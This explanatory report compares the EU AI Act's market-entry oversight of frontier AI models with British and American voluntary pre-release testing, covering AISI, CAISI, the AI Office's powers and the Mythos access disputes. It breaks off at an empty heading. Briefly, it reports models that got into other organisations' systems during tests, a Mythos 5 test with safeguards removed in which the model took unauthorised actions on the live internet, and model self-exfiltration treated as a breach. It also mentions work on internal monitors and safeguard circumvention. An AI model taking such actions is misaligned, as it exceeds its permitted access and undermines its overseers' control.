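# Government action before a frontier AI model is released, compared with oversight at market entry

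## The stages of a model's release and the points at which a state can act

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can write a letter, fix a program or search software for security holes. Governments worry that the strongest models could also help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon, or could cause damage that nobody asked for. Government bodies in Britain and the United States test frontier models with the developers' consent, sometimes before public release. The European Union's AI Act centers on the moment when a company places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay for it.

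A frontier AI model's release takes months and goes through several stages, and a state can do quite different things at each of them. People often contrast prevention before release with oversight at market entry, which makes release sound like a single event.

### From training to later updates

In the first stage, training, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, and then trains the result further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Outsiders see almost nothing of this, and the developer can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. Even so, the European Commission said that the duties on each of the most advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

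Next, usually, comes internal deployment: the developer puts the model to real work inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate this both from development, where the tool is not yet in operation, and from external deployment, where customers or the public get it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The company may also let the model change experimental code or start training runs, permissions that no outside customer would get. A released product leaves traces that a regulator can follow, such as user complaints, press reports and the scrutiny of competitors. A model at work inside the company leaves none, so the state hears about it only if the company chooses to speak or a law makes it. (Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported models that got into other organisations' systems during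 tests.)

Outside testing may start while the model is still in internal use. A government body or a private firm gets access and tests how much the model could help with, say, a cyberattack. The two main government bodies here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and neither is a regulator. According to the German news item *Wenn KI unbequem wird*, developers can give CAISI variants of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards would otherwise mask. These tests are "pre-release" if they happen before general release, even if a few chosen companies already have the model.

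The next stage is restricted release, in which a developer gives only selected organisations access to a model. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to give to everyone. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the model went to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Developers had restricted access before, but mostly for commercial reasons, selling the better model as a premium product. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic said it limited access to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt.

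General release opens the model to the public in one of two forms, and the difference matters to regulators. Most leading developers keep the model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so they can change it or switch it off. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can copy and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Market entry often coincides with general release but is distinct from it. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that even a model that never reaches the public may fall under the AI Act.

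Developers also keep changing a model after its release. They retrain it, connect it to new tools and loosen or tighten its safeguards, so the model a tester examined in March may differ from the one people use in June. EU rules require developers of the most capable models to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the developer also decides what counts as material. The problem is worse for internal models because they can change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect.

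### What a state can do

At any of these stages a state may have more or less to work with. Roughly from weakest to strongest, it can:

1. Be told. The developer informs the state that a model exists or that training is about to start. President Biden's executive order of 2023 contained a duty to report some information before training, as *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) notes. President Trump revoked the order shortly after taking office.
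2. See documents. Officials read the developer's own account of the model, its risks and its safeguards. The Commission has sent out its first formal requests of this kind, Soares reports, asking how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they watch a model after it reaches the market.
3. Test. Officials or their contractors use the model themselves, and no longer depend on the developer's description of it.
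4. Require safeguards. The state orders a change, and the model may stay in use if the developer makes it. One researcher whom Soares interviewed, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, suggested cutting a model's internet access until the developer has solved a safety problem.
5. Approve. The developer may not release the model until a public body has said yes.
6. Block. The developer needs no permission, but the state may step in and halt or restrict a particular release.
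7. Recall. The state can reach a model that people already use and have the developer take it back.

One body can hold several of these powers at once. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office has had these powers only since 2 August 2026.

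The ranking of the strongest powers is debatable. Approval and blocking can both keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens when the state does nothing. If the law requires approval, an office that is short of staff or unsure of its evidence holds the model up simply by not deciding. If the office only has the power to block, the model is released unless the office finds the danger, makes its case and acts in time. Approval therefore burdens every developer it covers, including the harmless ones, while a blocking power affects only those against whom the state uses it. Recall goes furthest in one sense, since it undoes a release that has already happened. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own computers may involve little more than switching it off, but recalling an open-weight model has almost no effect.

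### Timing, access and power

An oversight regime has three separate features: timing (when the state examines the product), access (whether the state can insist on examining it) and power (whether the state can keep it from users). States have combined these features in very different ways for older products.

A medicine gets the strictest treatment. The company has to give the regulator detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, and it may not sell the drug until the regulator has approved it. The state looks early, it has a right to look, and without its consent nothing happens. (Nuclear plants get even closer attention. Kwon and Casper mention that the American regulator keeps inspectors on site, with access to monitoring data in real time.)

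A toy sold in Europe usually reaches the shop without any official having seen it. The maker identifies the hazards, designs against them, declares that the toy conforms to the law and attaches the CE mark. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that the law sets broad requirements, which European standards bodies turn into detailed technical rules. The rules are voluntary, but a maker who follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the rules cover. Inspectors can still examine the toy once it is on sale and order the maker to withdraw it.

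Anyone can normally put up a website without getting permission or filing a declaration. The law applies from the first day, but a court or regulator usually gets involved after somebody has complained.

Mythos is the clearest example of a state examining a frontier model early without the power to stop its release. Britain's AISI published the results of its cyber tests within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk. But AISI had the model because Anthropic provided it. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) admires the institute's speed but writes that the British approach still depends entirely on the goodwill of developers. If the tests had gone badly, AISI could have warned Anthropic and ministers, but it could not have stopped a release.

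The EU was in nearly the opposite position. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not yielded access. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once the office's enforcement powers began in August. In early June the EU agreed with Anthropic that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get the successor model Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was not testing that model until September, five months after the original announcement, but had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. By then, however, the AI Office could call on a developer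 to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, which AISI has never had the power to do.

The US arrangement is closer to the UK's. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers are to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly excludes a licensing requirement, according to *Trump KI-Verordnung* on the German trade site Dr. Web. As in the UK, access comes before release, but the US government has no right to inspect a model and no power to block its release.

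### The contrast as its proponents draw it

In CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, draws a common contrast between Europe, Britain and the United States. Under the AI Act, she writes, a developer's obligations begin when it places a model on the European market, so a company that keeps its model in a closed preview may never trigger them. Britain built an institute to test models itself, with secure procedures and close ties to its American counterpart. Washington is moving toward access to models before release and control on national security grounds. In her account, Europe has legal authority but lacks a laboratory that companies and security agencies would trust with a sensitive model.

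According to The Decoder, Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was sidelined because Mythos was not on the market. If it had been, she said, Anthropic would have faced binding obligations. Farrell largely agrees but takes a more favourable view of the EU's position, because it has enforcement power that Britain lacks. He also notes that this power is limited, since the Act does not require approval before the most capable general-purpose models go on sale, whereas EU law requires it for medicines and aircraft.

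The strongest version of the contrast is that the UK and US governments look for dangers while few people still have access to a model, whereas the EU waits until a product reaches the market and then holds its maker to the law. The following sections test this claim.

### Where the contrast came from

Britain's involvement goes back to a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed a non-binding declaration there on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and the British government launched the AI Safety Institute to test new models, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2023). The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States set up its own institute, the forerunner of CAISI, and in 2024 the two governments agreed to share test methods and exchange staff. The approach was cooperative from the start. The UK government's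 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, produced for the summit, collected good practices for companies and left them to judge which applied.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, developers made written promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One was to give trusted actors, including the companies' home governments, details too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate". That promise belongs on the lowest rungs of the ladder, and each company could decide what was appropriate. The commitments also lacked whistleblower protections, which *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found in most of the other frameworks it examined.

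The European approach is older and at first had little to do with frontier models. EU product law developed around machines, toys and medical devices. The maker assesses the risk, the product enters the market at an identifiable moment, and the maker monitors it afterwards. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and applied that pattern to AI systems with risky uses, such as screening job applicants. Kwon and Casper trace three assumptions to this kind of law and find their effects in both American and European rules. The assumptions are that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin at market entry.

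General-purpose models did not fit the pattern well, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Mondaq's article compares high-risk AI systems to supersonic aircraft, and the most powerful general-purpose models to jet engines that other manufacturers can build into many civilian or military products. The early drafts of the Act covered high-risk systems. The final text, in force since August 2024, added separate duties for the developers of these models.

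## The European Union's rules and the case for acting at market entry

The AI Act is a product law, and most of its duties for AI models depend on a model being placed on the EU market. Article 3(9), which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote, defines this as "the first making available" of a model on that market. A model is therefore placed on the market only once, and every later sale or download is further supply of the same model.

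The Commission's examples of market entry include opening an API (the connection through which other companies' software uses a model), uploading the model to a public site for download, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and building it into a chatbot or a phone app. The list also covers some uses inside the developer's own company. It is less clear whether a release to a few chosen partners counts.

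### Why EU law uses this moment

EU product law developed to let goods cross borders within the single market. If each of the 27 member countries ran its own check before sale, a manufacturer might need 27 permissions. EU legislators therefore set common requirements for products such as toys and made manufacturers responsible for meeting them. The AI Act applies the same approach to AI models.

A company can easily tell a regulator what day it opened its API, but it would struggle to say what day a partly trained model became capable enough to worry about. Developers compress, merge and retrain models in overlapping steps, and the European Commission concedes that this makes it hard to distinguish one model and its lifecycle from the next.

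The launch also establishes which firm is responsible, which the Act calls the "provider". The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It can be based anywhere, but a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before launch. For example, an American developer might supply its model only to an American customer, who builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would treat the developer as the provider unless the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the customer would take over the provider's duties.

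The same rules apply in all 27 countries, and for general-purpose models the Commission alone enforces them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement and critics have accused some of being inconsistent and understaffed.

And nobody queues. A developer that considers its duties fulfilled can launch on the day it has chosen, without waiting for an official's signature.

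### What developers of the most capable models must do

In principle, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Much heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act defines chiefly as those whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models that it considers equivalent. Publishing a model's parameters under an open-source licence exempts its provider from some paperwork only if the model is not classed as having systemic risk.

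A provider's first duty is to notify the Commission. Under *Article 52* of the Act, it must do so within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The duty can arise months before the model meets the threshold, because developers reserve computing power long before they use it and can calculate in advance roughly how much a training run will take. The Commission therefore expects them to make an estimate before the large training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting during training and notify the Commission if that expectation changes.

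The notification should include the estimated amount of computation, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer arrived at it. Officials can learn from a number such as 2.3 × 10^25 that a large model is coming, but almost nothing about what it will be able to do.

A developer that contests the classification carries the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts of them. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards take a model out of the class, because the risk they are meant to contain still exists. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company.

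*Article 55* adds four continuing duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

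The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission counts it as such a breach if an intruder steals a model's parameters or the model copies itself out of the developer's systems.

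The developer does all of this itself or hires someone to help. It can meet all these duties without a public official ever using the model.

### The check that high-risk systems need and these models do not

A different part of the Act covers AI systems used for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the legal requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and usually registers the system in an EU database. Under Article 83, national authorities can act on missing or incorrect paperwork alone, and can take the system off the market if the provider does not correct it. For most of the listed uses, the provider may do the assessment itself, so even high-risk systems rarely need an official's approval before they are sold.

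General-purpose models with systemic risk need no conformity assessment and carry no CE mark. The Act instead gives their developers continuing duties. A tool that ranks job applications must pass a formal check before sale, even though the far more versatile model inside it does not need one. An assessor can compare the tool with requirements for its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to compare it with.

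For now, the job-application tool is less regulated than the general-purpose model. Help Net Security reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

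### How the duties reach back before market entry

The text of the Act suggests that these duties begin before a model's launch. Recital 110, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, describes systemic risks as arising along the "entire lifecycle" of a model, and Article 55 expressly includes risks from development. If so, the common contrast between prevention in the UK and US and market oversight in the EU is inaccurate.

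In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. It considers every version the developer makes from then on, before or after launch, to be legally the same model. The developer has to assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

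The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A credible argument against the Commission's reading rests on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, concludes from this exclusion that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

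The two readings are easier to reconcile if the early duties apply only when a developer intends to launch the model. A developer that trains a model in order to sell it in the EU would have to manage the risks from the start, whereas a developer with no such plan might have no duties. The Commission's wording somewhat supports this interpretation, since it explains the duty to notify by referring to developers who train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. Market entry would then still determine which developers the law covers, even though their duties would begin earlier.

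The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets dates for these general duties. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), explains how a developer can show that it complies. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

Signatories write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the company's approach to all its models: when it will test during training, how much risk it accepts, and which safeguards it would need as models become more capable. It must also describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before market entry. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy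 within five business days.

Each Model Report covers one model and describes the risks the developer found, its analysis of them and what it did about them. According to BCLP, signatories must give the report to the AI Office before they place the model on the market.

Suppose a developer calculates on 1 January that its next training run will exceed the threshold, and plans to launch the model in September. It must notify the Commission by 15 January. If it takes all the time allowed, it confirms its Framework by 12 February, and the AI Office can read it about a week later. During the spring and summer, the company runs lighter tests at points it has fixed in advance, for instance whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. Before September, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they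 are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Once the risks are acceptable, it submits the Model Report and launches the model.

The AI Office in this example knows about the model about eight months before its public release. But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and neither the Framework nor the report starts a waiting period during which officials must read it. A company with a shorter schedule could confirm its Framework two weeks before launch and send it a week later, which would leave the AI Office about a week to read it before launch.

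A developer may also choose not to sign the Code, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the EU's rules, for example by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. The European Commission warns such companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Samwald and colleagues state that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

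### What the Commission may do since August 2026

The powers that the Commission acquired on 2 August 2026, and exercises through the AI Office, are in four articles.

- Under *Article 91* it may request the documents that developers have to keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply.
- Under *Article 92* the AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member-country representatives. It may do so to check compliance if the documents were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts.
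- Under *Article 93* it may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A request to reduce a risk must rest on an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. The article attaches no such condition to restriction, withdrawal or recall, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate".
- Under *Article 101* it may fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

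A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request risks the fine. Christoph puts the 3 percent maximum at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach it lists. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount.

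*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July, allows the Commission to ask for a model's parameters and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators try. On paper, these powers go well beyond testing a model with the access a customer has.

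The European Commission clearly believes that it may evaluate an unreleased model, but Article 92 neither grants this power explicitly nor rules it out. The article gives two grounds for an evaluation and does not mention market entry. The Commission's guidelines refer to requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which in its view begins with pre-training. A developer could answer that a model still in development falls outside the Act's definition. Some press reports state that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, which matches its position but presents its interpretation as settled law. Nothing in the article requires the AI Office to test any model before launch, so it would be wrong to describe such evaluations as routine inspections.

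The July regulation also gives the European Commission something close to a blocking power. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this before it opens formal proceedings, and it needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

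"Preventing" suggests that the order can come before launch as well as after it. However, the regulation's legal basis could be challenged. The Commission based it on two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings about fines. A developer could argue that an order to keep a model off the market goes beyond an arrangement for such proceedings. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, and that the interim order only makes that power effective in an emergency.

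### Enforcement so far

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". In these talks, which started in 2025, developers explain to the AI Office how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The office used one of those powers within a month. Mondaq reports that on 29 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets. One set contained the safety questions that Soares described, on security, independent testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

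The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests did not cover every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. A company that talks openly may therefore never receive a formal demand. In practice, this is closer to the British and American cooperative approach than the Act's wording suggests, although a company in Europe knows that the Commission can take formal action if it stops talking.

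Staffing limits how far the AI Office can use its powers. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA helps with its own specialists. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models, so the office cannot simply hire the staff it lacks.

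Christoph looks for a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against several others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the proceedings still made companies that had treated the law as a formality begin to take it seriously. The same may be true of AI developers, but after a year without a decision, a developer may already have replaced the frontier model under investigation.

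### The case for the design, and the charge that it comes too late

Defenders of the EU approach can first point out that it already demands a lot of developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, writes that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices", though it says the benefit depends on wide adoption. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI". A developer in California or Hangzhou that wants customers in the EU's 27 countries has to accept these powers, whatever its own government requires.

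The design also suits a regulator with few staff. The European Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally during training in order to "ensure timely market placement". If its 40 safety specialists had to approve every frontier model, they would spend much of their time on models that raise no concern, and would delay the release of those models. Under the present rules, they can choose which models to examine. Responsibility also stays with the company, which cannot defend itself after an accident by pointing to an official's approval.

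Critics object that the regulator still sees the model too late. Before launch, the AI Office normally receives only documents written by the developer: an estimate of computing power, a general Framework and a report on the model that may arrive shortly before release. The office can begin an evaluation to check compliance only after it has found the developer's information insufficient, consulted the board and given the company time to provide access. If the developer has published the parameters by then, a recall would be ineffective. Some of these critics want the EU to require authorisation before release.

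Nothing in the Act obliges the Commission to wait for market entry. It learns of a large training run early on and can ask questions from then on. On its own reading of the Act, it can also ask for access to the model. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary", Agence Europe reported. In an emergency, the Commission can try to stop a launch by interim order. If it still acts too late, the cause is more likely to be a lack of staff or caution about using new powers than the choice of market entry as the trigger.

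The case for acting at market entry is a good one when developers intend to sell in the EU. They have a strong reason to cooperate early, because the Commission can later make the launch expensive or impossible. The case is weaker for a model that its developer keeps off the European market.

It also omits what the interim order requires. The Commission has to find an apparent infringement, and danger alone is not enough. The two will often coincide, since a developer that leaves a serious systemic risk unaddressed breaks Article 55, but someone has to notice the risk first. To find an apparent infringement before a launch, the AI Office needs either its own test results or good grounds for distrusting the developer's, and neither the Act nor the Code makes testing by officials a regular part of the months before release.

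## Britain's testing before release, without a power to block

In Britain, public officials regularly test frontier models in the months before general release, a step the EU rules leave out. They work at AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, and have no legal power over the models they test.

### What AISI gets and what it gives back

In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's job was to "build an evidence base" on the risks of AI, inform government decisions and help make AI more secure. AISI had tested more than 30 models by then. After a test, AISI assesses the model's safeguards and suggests improvements to the company, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the minister's written answer.

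The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models through voluntary arrangements with individual developers. According to its blog, it has continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguard testing. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

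No statute sets the terms of testing, so AISI and each developer have to agree on which version of a model AISI receives, with which safeguards and for how long. AISI may receive a snapshot, which is a copy of the model from some point in development, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A snapshot lets testers start early, but the developer may keep training the model afterwards.

The state of the safeguards matters at least as much. Anthropic said that for a test of Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, the safeguards had been deliberately removed and the model had access to the internet, according to *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. AISI disclosed that the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI has also tested the monitors that frontier companies run internally, so it has seen part of how some companies control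 their own systems, which an ordinary customer would not see.

No law guarantees AISI a minimum testing period. The quick publication of its results on Claude Mythos Preview does not show how long the testers had the model.

AISI publishes some of its findings but no register of which developers have submitted which models, and ministers have declined to supply that information. In January 2026 Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether AISI has tested a particular model unless AISI or the developer announces it.

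After the tests, the developer decides whether to release the model. MPs on the Commons committee that covers business and technology asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would investigate at once and could pause training or deployment, or cancel the release. Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men added the caveat that a developer does not always control a model that runs on another company's computers.

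These are serious promises, and the companies made them in front of Parliament. But each company would still judge whether the evidence was convincing, after spending a great deal of money on the product.

### The case for asking instead of ordering

The best argument for the British approach is that it gave the government a working laboratory years before a law could have taken effect. Mythos Preview appeared four months before the EU's AI Office got its enforcement powers. At that time, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

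The British government also backed this work with £360 million, according to The Star. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Britain began by hiring staff who know how to test models, without whom a legal right to inspect them would be of little use.

Trust also matters, though it is harder to measure. A developer that gives AISI a model with its safeguards off is sharing something it would not want a competitor or a hostile government to obtain, and it may also be showing officials an embarrassing flaw. It has less reason to hesitate if those officials cannot fine it or delay its launch. A regulator with a warrant can obtain the model and the documents, but would probably find it harder to get the developer's engineers to point out what worries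 them.

A voluntary arrangement can also cover models that a law might miss. A British statute that applied only to models placed on the British market could have excluded Mythos Preview, much as the AI Act arguably did.

Other governments also benefit because AISI publishes results. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that they do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation by downloading them, as it has done with recent Chinese models, but it can only do this after they are released.

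It is less clear how much this testing changes what companies release. Narayan said in December 2025 that AISI works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* cites an encouraging finding from AISI's own report that, over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours. AISI's advice may well have contributed, but the developers also had their own reasons to improve, and the two effects cannot be separated using this figure. The figure also comes from models whose developers had agreed to the testing.

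### Where access gave way

After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, MPs on the science and technology committee understood that developers had agreed to submit new models for testing. By 2024 Politico was reporting that the institute had not been able to get some of them before release, and the committee raised the matter in its final report of that Parliament, according to Computer Weekly. The MPs recommended that the next government publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, a sanction that needed no new law, as UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports. Under the government that followed, Narayan refused to give a running commentary, which is close to the opposite policy.

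In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving AISI access. If so, the breach was temporary. According to the parliamentary question of January 2026, the company gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, and the research memorandum dates from the weeks before that question. The episode shows the arrangement's basic weakness, which is that a developer could skip one model and return for the next without breaking any law.

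Claude Mythos 5.1 was a more serious case. Anthropic launched it as a restricted release on 1 September 2026, and the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

Anthropic did not explain the decision in detail. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's story. In its launch announcement, the company had said that only vetted organisations would get the model, all of them in the United States for the time being, and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation,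 that the US government had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out.

AISI replied mildly in a letter published that month, which the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes. AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", and that it was in daily conversation with the company. In a statement to IT Pro for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release just the week before.

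So Anthropic had not singled AISI out. That is a fair point in the company's defence, but it offers Britain little reassurance, because AISI had been the only foreign government body with access to the first Mythos and was now treated like every other foreign organisation. AISI also could not have learned the same things from Fable 5.1, the version that Anthropic released more widely. Dünya reports that Fable 5.1 is built on the same underlying model but has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, the two areas in which testers most need to see what the model can do without safeguards.

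The same thing seemed to happen three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it on the ground that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company answered Kelly's questions.

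If the report is right, voluntary testing can now fail even when the developer is willing. Anthropic and OpenAI could want to work with AISI and still withhold a model because the US government had asked them to. A British law requiring access would give the companies a reason to refuse the US request, but it would not remove the problem, because they would then face conflicting demands from two governments.

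By October the British government had regained at least some of its access to models before release. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the US government and the developers to keep AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks included a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

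He also acknowledged that the result might not last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," he said, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Diplomacy secured access this time, but the government may have to negotiate again for later models.

### What Parliament's committees want

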